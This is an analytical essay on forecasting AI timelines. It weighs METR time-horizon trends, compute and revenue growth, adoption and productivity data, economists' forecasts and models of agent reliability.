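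Not all doublings of a time horizon are equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises at a nearly constant rate outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

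This may explain some of the fast growth since 2024. GPT-4o, released that year, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes by the end of 2025. More than two of the nearly six doublings between them fell in the easy stretch below 30 minutes. The other three and a half came after it, so the scale doesn't explain all of the growth. Still, a forecaster who extends the trend from 12 hours should perhaps give the doublings below 30 minutes less weight.

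### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a useful check because it combines about 40 benchmarks from many fields. Wiblin reports that the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024. It then rose two to three times faster from September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) arrived, and the faster pace continued into mid-2026. He also reports that METR's doubling time fell from seven months to four after the middle of 2024, a speed-up of 1.75 times. The acceleration began at about the same time in both series but was larger in the index, though Wiblin says that other ways of dividing up the index data show a smaller acceleration.

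The index and the 80% horizon are not independent evidence, because both measure much the same models, mostly on problems with checkable answers. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. If that is right, steady growth in the index and exponential growth in the horizon are nearly the same claim in different units, and a forecaster who has updated on one has already updated on most of the other.

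People are also tempted to use the rule to convert index scores into horizons that nobody has measured. Naam shows a chart in which Todd does this with Anthropic's version of the index and gets horizons of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available. Naam thinks such figures badly misrepresent what AI can do in real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a test by Epoch AI itself in which the two models at the top of the index fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

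### S-curves and damped trends

Growth in a technology often follows an S-curve, which climbs slowly, then steeply, then levels off near a ceiling. The usual mathematical version is the logistic curve, and its early part is almost exactly exponential. Call the ceiling K, the logistic curve's value H and the value of the matching exponential E. Then

H = E × (1 − H/K)

At 1% of the ceiling, the S-curve is 1% below the exponential. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below, and only at half the ceiling has it fallen behind by a full doubling. The interval for Opus 4.6 extended to less than half of METR's central estimate. So if AI's horizon is on an S-curve, it could get halfway to its ceiling before a single measurement of that quality gave the bend away. (A run of several models would reveal it somewhat sooner.)

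If the S-curve's ceiling were 100 hours, it would be only 12% below the exponential at a horizon of 12 hours, well within METR's margin of error, but AI would never reach tasks that take a working month. METR gives this as a reason not to fit logistic curves to its data. It has seen no sign of a slowdown, and with data from only the early part of the curve, tiny differences in the measurements would produce very different ceilings.

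The data so far count against a single logistic curve, because the growth rate on such a curve can only fall, while METR's doubling times get shorter when measured over more recent periods. AI progress may well be a series of S-curves, with reasoning models starting a new one in 2024, so a forecaster could still expect a ceiling. But she couldn't predict from this when the current curve will level off or whether another will follow.

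Statisticians who forecast other things have a general remedy for trends that might not last. In 1985 Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie proposed a method that shrinks the trend a little more with each period ahead. If the quantity now grows by b per period, then

forecast for h periods ahead = current level + b × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

where φ is a number between 0 and 1. If φ were 1, this would be a straight line. If it is 0.9, the first period adds 90% of b, the second 81%, and the total can never exceed 9 times b. Gardner and McKenzie tried the method on 1,001 series from the first of the M-competitions, a set of contests in which Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues compared forecasting methods on real data. It was more accurate than extending a straight line, especially at long range, and damped trends remained a strong benchmark in the later contests.

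"Long range" in that first contest meant at most six years, and the series came mainly from business, economics and population statistics, so what worked there may not work for AI. In March 2025, extending the seven-month trend gave a forecast of 3.3 hours for the following February, which was too low, and damping the trend would have made the forecast even lower. Still, the result shows that straight lines usually overshoot at long range, so a forecaster who extends one to 2035 needs a reason to think that AI is an exception.

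### Does a trend need an explanation?

The physicist David Deutsch would refuse to extend a trend at all without a specific account of what causes it. He thinks predicting that a trend will continue without such an account is like saying that a wizard did it, and he regards theories that don't explain anything as a greater danger to science than theories that nobody can test. Some trends have to break, and forecasters don't always need a statistical test to see it. Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its early 2026 rate, it would equal the entire world's GDP in early 2028.

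Others answer that a forecaster can estimate how long a trend will last without knowing its causes. A common rule of thumb, Lindy's law, is that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. The reasoning is that someone who observes a trend at a random point in its life is as likely to be in the first half as in the second. If the trend is *a* years old, the chance that it lasts at least another *x* years is *a* / (*a* + *x*).

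At the end of 2026, the growth in METR's series since 2019 is about eight years old. By this rule, it has a 36% chance of lasting through 2040. The faster growth since 2024 is three years old. It has an 18% chance of lasting through 2040 but a 75% chance of lasting another year, so the rule gives a fairly confident forecast for 2027 and a weak one for 2040.

The rule that a trend will last about as long again as it already has depends on when the forecaster says the trend began, much as a fitted trend depends on the window of data chosen. The rule also assumes that we observe the trend at a random moment, but people tend to notice trends when they are most striking. A forecaster who applies the rule every day will conclude every day that the trend is halfway through its life, even on the day it ends. Defenders of the rule can accept all of these objections, because they offer it only as a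 starting point for someone who has no better information. They and their critics disagree about how much better information we have.

Causal accounts can fail too. One example is the belief that AI agents would stay unreliable until models could learn on the job. In late 2025, forecasters would have done better by simply extending the trend. Deutsch's demand for a causal account seems too strict for a forecast of next year but about right for a forecast of 2040, because by then the causes of the trend will have had time to change.

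### What the trend runs on

AI companies improve their models by using more computing power, spending more on people and data, and finding better algorithms. Computing power is the easiest to count. Wiblin reports that the amount available worldwide triples every year. But the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year, so the rest of the growth has to come from better chips and from AI taking a larger share of what the factories make.

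A rough calculation shows why the AI industry can't keep tripling its computing power every year. Over the past ten years the price of a given amount of computing power fell by about 30% a year, so suppose that chips improve by 1.4 times a year. Together with the extra machines, this means that the computing power produced worldwide grows about 1.7 times a year. To triple its own computing power, the industry has to increase its share of production by nearly 1.8 times a year. If it started with a tenth of the world's production, it would be using all of it in about four years. After that its computing power could grow only 1.7 times a year, doubling about half as often as before. If horizons kept pace with computing power, a four-month doubling time would become eight months.

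The tenth is an assumption, and manufacturers could build machines faster if customers paid enough. The rent for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December and July even though much better chips had come out, which is already a sign of strain. Money will run short at about the same time. Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending at about $600 billion in 2026. If it doubled every year, it would reach $9.6 trillion in 2030, or close to 9% of current annual world output. Investors might pay that if AI were already transforming the economy, but otherwise it is hard to see where the money would come from.

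These limits give a long-run forecaster reason to expect slower growth from around 2030, regardless of benchmark scores in 2026. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 can accept every figure above without changing her forecast, because she expects AGI to arrive before the limits slow growth.

### Research that speeds itself up

Better algorithms could also make up for scarcer chips, particularly if AI finds those algorithms. METR's November report on Anthropic is the main evidence that this has begun. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason.

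Whether the trend in AI capability appears to have changed slope depends on which models a person can see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors), thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same slope before and after. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

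Naam is less convinced, because some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. But according to Rodriguez, METR considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, and judged that they might have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it lasted so long. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell who is right. Even Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in Mother Jones, says it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research.

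Anthropic's employees told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If the company is progressing only 1.9 times as fast, either the employees are overestimating their productivity or most of their extra output doesn't speed up work on the next model. The second explanation would make sense if researchers now have more ideas than they have computing power to test. METR reported no evidence of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further progress, but thezvi notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding.

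If the feedback is real and strong enough, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the previous one. Any number of doublings then takes less than 40 months in total, so the formula gives an infinite horizon at 40 months. Something not included in the formula would stop the growth before then. The table compares this curve with a constant four-month doubling time and with a damped trend in which φ is 0.9 for each four-month period. All three start from 12 hours.

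| Time ahead | Damped trend | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 65 hours | 96 hours | 125 hours |
| 3 years | 550 hours | 6,100 hours | 45 million hours |
| 10 years | 4,700 hours | 13 billion hours | No finite value |

Thirteen billion hours is more than six million working years, and a "task" of that length is probably meaningless. So the middle column can't be a literal forecast for the mid-2030s, even though it looks like the cautious choice.

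After one year the three curves differ by less than a factor of two, while METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 13. A forecaster can therefore extend the trend by a year without deciding which curve is right, but the measurement at the end of that year will hardly help her choose between them. After three years, even a measurement that imprecise could distinguish the curves, provided METR had long enough tasks.

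## What do revenue, adoption and productivity say about transformative AI?

Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, so forecasters who use it avoid some of the problems with METR's tasks. They don't have to estimate how long a person would take to do the same work, or ask whether the work is realistic. But they can't learn from a company's accounts how much AI could earn without being anywhere near AGI, and people who agree on the sales figures disagree widely about that.

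### The latest figures

Anthropic published its accounts in October, before its stock market debut in November. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders know its finances mainly from leaks.

| Measure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue for July to September | $17.0 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic, run rate on 31 October | $81 billion | Company filing, with no independent check |
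| OpenAI, revenue for July to September | $10 billion | An unnamed person; OpenAI declined to comment |
| OpenAI, run rate at the end of November | $50 billion | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |

*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, then adding a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. One busy month can therefore raise the figure a lot. Anthropic also warns investors that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

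A report of OpenAI's annualized revenue has already misled people once this autumn. At the end of September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, put the figure at nearly $70 billion. OpenAI had told its investors that month that it was about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reported that AI shares fell after a correction in October. Annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below the company's internal target, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources in Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*.

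The two run rates add up to $131 billion. They aren't perfectly comparable, because their dates are a month apart and Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

Quarterly revenue gives a steadier picture of growth. Anthropic took in $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering* puts OpenAI's growth at 18% in the second quarter and roughly 50% in the third, which implies revenues of about $5.7 billion, $6.7 billion and $10 billion. Their combined revenue grew by about 75% in the second quarter and 48% in the third. A year at the second-quarter pace would multiply revenue by more than nine, and a year at the third-quarter pace by a little under five. In October, Anthropic's run rate rose by 14%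 while OpenAI's apparently did not change. A year at that combined pace would multiply the total by only 2.6.

Commentators disagree about why Anthropic's growth slowed over the summer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's coding agent and other products is close to saturation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi blames a period when customers disliked several Claude models and OpenAI's looked good by comparison. He expected growth to pick up again in the last quarter of the year.

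The monthly pattern slightly supports thezvi's view. Anthropic's run rate was $47 billion in May and $71 billion at the end of September. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, which approximates the run rate in mid-August. The run rate therefore grew by about 13% a month until August, then about 3% a month through September, then 14% in October. Growth wouldn't normally rebound like that in a saturated market. But October is only one month, and OpenAI's sales stalled at about the same time, so Anthropic may have taken some of its new sales from OpenAI.

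### How far is $10 trillion?

Ten trillion dollars a year is about 9% of current world output. If the two companies' combined run rate grows by the same factor every year, the time they need to reach a target is

years = log(target ÷ current run rate) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Starting from $131 billion, this gives:

| Combined run rate | Growing 10 times a year | Growing 3 times a year | Growing 1.5 times a year |
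|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.9 years | 1.9 years | 5.0 years |
| $6 trillion | 1.7 years | 3.5 years | 9.4 years |
| $10 trillion | 1.9 years | 3.9 years | 10.7 years |

The companies would pass $10 trillion in 2028, 2030 or 2037, depending almost entirely on the growth factor. If OpenAI's starting run rate really had been $70 billion, the date at threefold growth would be less than two months earlier. Over the past nine months, the pair's growth has fallen from near the top of the table's range to a little below the middle.

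Tenfold growth has a precedent of sorts in Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that it rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, growing about ninefold and then twelvefold. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of the same months in 2025. But this growth started from a very small base, and a company can grow tenfold from $41 million without attracting notice outside its industry.

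Other large firms slowed much earlier. Google's revenue grew by 92% in 2005, 73% in 2006, 56% in 2007 and 31% in 2008, when it took in about $22 billion. Data from the investment firm ICONIQ suggest a rule of thumb for fast-growing software companies: each time revenue doubles, the growth rate falls by a third to a half. If the AI companies' revenue is now tripling each year (a growth rate of 200%) and the rule applies from here on, their revenue would reach $10 trillion in about 10 years with the growth rate falling by a third per doubling, or about 30 years with it falling by half. Without any slowdown, it would take under four years.

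The rule comes from much smaller companies, and it failed badly for Anthropic until this summer because the company's growth rate rose as it got bigger. Size alone doesn't prevent doubling either, since Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in each of its 2024 and 2025 financial years, from $27 billion to $130 billion. Still, a forecast that revenue will triple every year until 2030 requires something no company of this size has done, and the forecaster should have a reason for it beyond the trend.

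In early July 2026, Wiblin put OpenAI and Anthropic on track for a combined run rate of over $200 billion by the end of the year. If OpenAI stays at $50 billion, Anthropic would have to grow from $81 billion to $150 billion in two months. In May, a sceptic of such extrapolations offered to bet that Anthropic's run rate would be below $125 billion at the end of 2026 and below $200 billion on 1 June 2027. The sceptic will very probably be right about December, because Anthropic would need to grow by 24% a month to reach $125 billion. The June bet is much harder to call, because growth of 14% a month, the rate for October, would take Anthropic to $200 billion at almost exactly that date.

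### Could narrow AI earn that much?

The philosopher Stefan Schubert thinks revenue is the evidence against long timelines that depends least on theory. Spending needs less interpretation than older forecasts that compared computers with the human brain, or than METR's tasks, which are tidier than most jobs. He accepts that hype can explain high share prices, but he doesn't find it especially cautious to assume that people who use AI every day are wrong about its value. On plausible extrapolations, AI becomes a large share of the economy within a decade. Very long timelines would require growth to slow dramatically, and Schubert thinks the burden of proof is on those who expect that.

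Yarrow Bouchard, who doubts that AGI is near, replies that narrow AI, which is good at some kinds of work but doesn't match people in every kind, can also earn a great deal. Today's revenue isn't a sign that AGI is coming, even though revenue of $10 trillion might be impossible without it. One would first have to show that revenue will reach that level, and the usual reason for expecting it to is that AGI is coming.

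Investors mostly seem to side with Bouchard. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, and it would surely have been worth several times that if the market had expected it to earn trillions of dollars a year by 2030. Anthropic's own plans are also more modest. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports spending commitments of about $901 billion, half of them due by the end of 2030. To pay for them, the company needs revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which doesn't require AGI.

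Sceptics in the same debate compare AI companies to Jersey Mike's Subs, a sandwich chain whose revenue grew from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025. If that growth continued for long enough, the chain would overtake the US economy, yet nobody thinks it is about to invent AGI. The different timescales weaken the comparison. At 16% a year, the chain would need roughly sixty years, whereas AI companies growing threefold a year would reach $10 trillion in four years, and trends sometimes last that long.

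Another participant concedes that today's revenue proves little but argues that Bouchard's reply weakens as revenue rises. The world spends perhaps $35 trillion a year on knowledge work. If AI is worth about six times what customers pay for it, then annual AI revenue of around $6 trillion would correspond to AI replacing all of that work. Because customers take time to adopt a technology, even $1–3 trillion with strong growth would be fairly strong evidence of AGI or transformative AI. These numbers are rough, since the $35 trillion is an AI system's estimate and the ratio of six could easily be three or twelve.

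The argument seems right, though, and it fits with how likelihood ratios work. The leading internet and smartphone companies have reached something like $1 trillion a year combined without AGI, so a world with only narrow AI could plausibly produce $131 billion, or even several times that. A run rate of $131 billion is therefore only modestly more likely if AGI is near than if it is far off. Revenue of $6 trillion that was still growing fast would be hard to explain with narrow AI alone. Schubert and Bouchard could therefore agree on how to interpret every figure up to about $1 trillion and still disagree about whether revenue will go much higher.

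Revenue may also be a late signal. At threefold growth the run rate passes $6 trillion in the spring of 2030, so someone who expects AGI in 2028 doesn't expect conclusive evidence from revenue before then. Better AI also doesn't always bring in more money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been 52% instead of 47%. If several companies had AGI, competition could push prices down towards the cost of computing power, and the AI industry might earn far less than the value of the work it did.

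### Who pays, and how many firms use AI

Anthropic's revenue is concentrated among a few customers. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, report that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months, but most of the revenue comes from existing customers. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before.

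Far more consumers use AI than pay for it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. That implies about 1.2 billion people use it each week.

The most quoted measure of adoption by businesses comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys a large sample of firms every two weeks. It used to ask whether a firm had used AI in producing goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to nearly 10% in August 2025. Late that year the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share jumped to around 18%. Most of that jump came from the change in wording. For example, a builder who uses a chatbot to write adverts could reasonably answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Joining the two series would therefore overstate how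 fast adoption grew, and only changes measured under the same question are worth using as evidence.

Even a consistent series on the share of firms using AI doesn't show how much each firm uses it. A café whose owner once asked a chatbot for a menu counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its software department around AI agents. This is how revenue can grow thirteenfold while the share of firms using AI rises by only a few percentage points. Spending per customer is a better guide to how useful AI is to its heaviest users. The Census series is better for judging how far AI has spread through the economy, which matters more for some forecasts.

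### Does more code mean more output?

At Anthropic, both the use of AI and the resulting sales are visible. The company says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Over the year to the end of September, its revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million. This rise doesn't measure how much more each person gets done, because customers' demand for Claude grew enormously in the same period, and Anthropic would have sold more even if its staff had worked as before. It also bought far more computing power. Its spending on computing and infrastructure rose more than fourfold in the first nine months of the year, so revenue per dollar of that spending grew about threefold.

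In other companies a large increase in code may produce a small increase in finished software. Suppose writing code is 30% of the work of getting a product to customers, and AI makes this part ten times faster. The whole job then takes 73% as long as before, so the firm can release about 37% more products. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the gain would be only 43%, because somebody would still have to decide what to build, test it, fix it and persuade people to use it. Downloads may rise even less than releases, since users have no more time than before.

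In *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025), the programmer Mike Judge argued that if AI tools had made developers several times as productive, the number of new apps, games and websites should have risen sharply. He charted public counts of them and found no such rise. His data end before programmers started handing whole projects to agents in December 2025, so they are weak evidence about the tools of 2026. His method is still good because it counts things that people can use.

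Studies of workers have found a similar gap. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but the records showed essentially no effect on earnings or hours worked. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so this finding is also about older chatbots. Still, it shows that widespread use and some real time savings can occur without a visible change in the labour market.

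### Dynamos and the J-curve

The economic historian Paul David described an earlier gap of this kind in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power companies had been selling electricity from central stations since the early 1880s. Yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half. The big productivity gains came in the 1920s.

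Factory owners had good reason to electrify slowly. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. Many owners began by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor and keeping the shafts, which saved some fuel but brought few other benefits. The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. But that meant building new factories, and few owners would scrap an old one that still made money.

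Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why a technology of this sort can make productivity look worse before it looks better. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make $10 million of goods a year. The firm assigns ten of them to reorganise its work around AI, and production falls to $9 million. National accounts mostly don't count the reorganisation as output, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten are building something valuable. When they finish, all 100 go back to production and make $12 million of goods. Measured productivity rises by a third, which overstates the improvement because the statistics leave out the earlier investment that made it possible. After correcting for such hidden investments in computer hardware and software, the economists estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than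 in the official figures.

Flat productivity is therefore only weak evidence against rapid progress in AI. A forecaster might think there is a 70% chance of seeing no clear productivity gain by the end of 2027 if the fast model from the earlier example is true, and a 90% chance if the slow one is. Seeing no clear gain would then lower her probability for the fast model from 36% to about 30%. A failed research test would have lowered it to 26%, so productivity data for a whole economy would change her forecast less than one decent test of AI systems.

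People with short timelines could keep using the lag argument to dismiss every disappointing statistic, so it is only credible if they say in advance how long the lag should be. Forty years seems much too long for AI. Customers don't have to wait for infrastructure to be built, and ChatGPT gained its billion or so users in about four years. AI can also help firms reorganise, which an electric motor couldn't do. If AI capability keeps growing quickly and productivity is still flat in 2032, the comparison with the dynamo will look much weaker.

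### If diffusion sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw nearly the opposite lesson from electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity as normal too, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work. They expect diffusion to take decades because it depends on how fast institutions can change, which a better model does little to speed up.

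Safety concerns slow adoption further. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool from the software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in hospital patients. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed about two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. After failures like this, a hospital has good reason to test the next tool slowly, even if it scores well on a benchmark. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same caution will apply wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and that regulators will often require it.

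On this view, adoption figures come close to measuring what a forecaster wants to know, because AI can't transform the economy while most firms hardly use it. A slow rise in the Census series is therefore evidence against transformative AI arriving soon. It is much weaker evidence about AGI, since somebody could build AGI in 2028 and most firms could still be learning to use it in 2045. Some apparent disagreements about adoption data go away once each side says whether it is forecasting AGI or transformative AI.

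The AI Futures Project expects AI to transform AI research first, which requires diffusion inside only a handful of companies whose staff are unusually keen to adopt it. If those companies then produced systems far more capable than people, institutions might soon change faster than they have in the past. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that capability turns into power over the world so easily. The Census series can't settle this disagreement, which is about whether the fastest adopters can reach superintelligence without wider adoption.

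Anthropic's revenue growth is evidence against the diffusion view but doesn't refute it. Existing customers don't usually increase their spending ninefold in a year on a technology that organisations take decades to absorb. But those customers are concentrated among large firms, and mistakes in coding are easy to spot and have fairly minor consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that their theory predicts fast adoption under these conditions. They would find it much harder to explain similar growth in hospitals, courts or power stations.

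### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026 about how AI would affect the US economy. Respondents answered one set of questions on the assumption that AI progress would be very rapid. In this scenario, by 2030 AI outperforms the best humans at research, coding and leadership, produces award-winning creative work and can do nearly all physical tasks.

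Even then, the economists forecast economic growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. They expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, down from about 61% now. The AI specialists expected larger effects, but they too thought most people would still have jobs.

Schubert suspects that the respondents didn't fully take in the scenario, and that the economists haven't thought very much about AI and growth. It would be odd for the economy to look broadly familiar in 2050 if machines beat the best people at nearly everything in 2030. Others defend the economists. The researchers appear to have picked people who were already working on the economics of AI. And 3.5% growth is a bigger change than it sounds, because an ageing population might otherwise drag growth down to perhaps 1.75% by 2050. The economy would then double every 40 years instead of every 20.

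The employment forecast is also more dramatic. The share of American adults in the labour force has stayed between 58% and 67% since records began in the 1940s, and the pandemic lowered it by only about three points. A fall to 55% would set a record low.

But neither figure amounts to another industrial revolution. The economists seem to think that something like AGI could arrive by 2030 and that AI still wouldn't be transformative by 2050, at least as measured by growth. If so, their answers aren't evidence against short AGI timelines, although people sometimes cite them as such. An economist could accept Kokotajlo's date for superhuman AI and still forecast 3.5% growth.

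These economists and Patel would both consider ordinary growth likely in 2027, so seeing it would be little evidence for one view over the other. Their forecasts differ only after the capable systems exist, when Patel would expect growth to take off and the economists would still forecast 3.5%.

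## What do reliability and performance on messy work say?

Patel and the economists both forecast what happens once AI can do nearly any job. Current systems can't, although they finish many software tasks that take a person a day or more. They still fail too often for an employer to give them a whole job unsupervised, and they fail most often on tasks where nobody has clearly defined success.

### Assisting a worker and replacing one

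An AI agent can be useful even if it fails half the time. Suppose a programmer has a task that would take her two hours, and an AI agent completes such tasks 50% of the time. She lets it try, spends 15 minutes checking the result, and does the work herself if it's wrong. On average she spends 75 minutes instead of 120.

Suppose her employer dismisses her and gives the agent forty such tasks a month. The agent gets about twenty wrong, and nobody notices the errors until they cause a problem. If the agent were 99% reliable, it would get one task wrong every two and a half months on average. A marketing department might accept that, but a payroll department probably wouldn't.

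How much time the programmer saves also depends on how long checking takes. If it took an hour, she would gain nothing by using the agent. Programmers can often test code in seconds, but checking a business strategy properly may take almost as long as writing one. In that sort of work, even an assistant has to be very reliable to be useful. Wiblin thinks an employer that wanted to remove its whole staff would have to wait several more doublings of AI's time horizon after the 50% horizon looks long enough.

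### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model that gives a number for "several". Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, then on a task of length t

chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

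This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. Under it, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Success on long tasks would follow this formula if each task were a chain of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and if agents rarely recovered from their mistakes.

The longest task the agent completes with probability p is then h × ln(p) / ln(0.5). The table applies this formula to a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. The last column shows the results if horizons double every four months.

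| Success rate required | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task | Delay behind the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 93 minutes | 7 months |
| 90% | 0.152 | 44 minutes | 11 months |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 4 minutes | 2 years |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 25 seconds | 3 years |

If the model is right, unreliability delays the replacement of workers but doesn't prevent it. Someone who expects a 50% horizon of one working month in 2027 would expect a 99% horizon of the same length around 2029. A forecaster who thinks unreliability will hold AI back until 2045 needs a reason to reject either the model or the doubling time.

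### The missing hour

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5, from December 2025, are dated but still a good test of Ord's model. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces METR's announcement. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes from that 50% horizon, but METR measured 27 minutes. Even if the 50% horizon were 1 hour 49 minutes, the bottom of METR's interval, the model would predict 35 minutes.

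Opus 4.5 wasn't the only model whose 80% horizon was shorter than Ord's model predicts. In the paper that introduced time horizons, Kwa and colleagues had already found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts a factor of about three. Opus 4.5 set a new record for the 50% horizon in late 2025, but a forecaster who cared about replacing workers would have seen no progress, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, already had an 80% horizon of 32 minutes.

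METR explained that Opus 4.5 did unusually well on longer tasks, which flattened its success curve. According to a commenter on the post, it completed about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen hours. That can't happen if only length matters. Another commenter noted that the two-to-four-hour tasks were mostly about cybersecurity, so the kind of task probably mattered too. METR also had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long.

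Some of the gap may also come from METR's method of fitting curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Applying both changes in full to Opus 4.5 would give 50% and 80% horizons of 188 and 54 minutes, a ratio of 0.29, which is close to Ord's 0.32. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the missing hour is not a precise measure of unreliability.

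By May, an early version of Claude Mythos had reached an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was about seven times Opus 4.5's figure of roughly half an hour, though METR had changed both its tasks and its curve-fitting between the two measurements.

### Do agents get steadier as they go?

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about the constant rate. A re-analysis by Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task:

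chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model, in which the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute the longer it has survived. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports that k was below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. On a task eight times as long as the 50% horizon, the constant-rate model gives a 0.4% chance of success, a k of 0.6 gives 9%, and a k of 0.37 gives 22%. Hamilton suggests that people are better at correcting their own errors.

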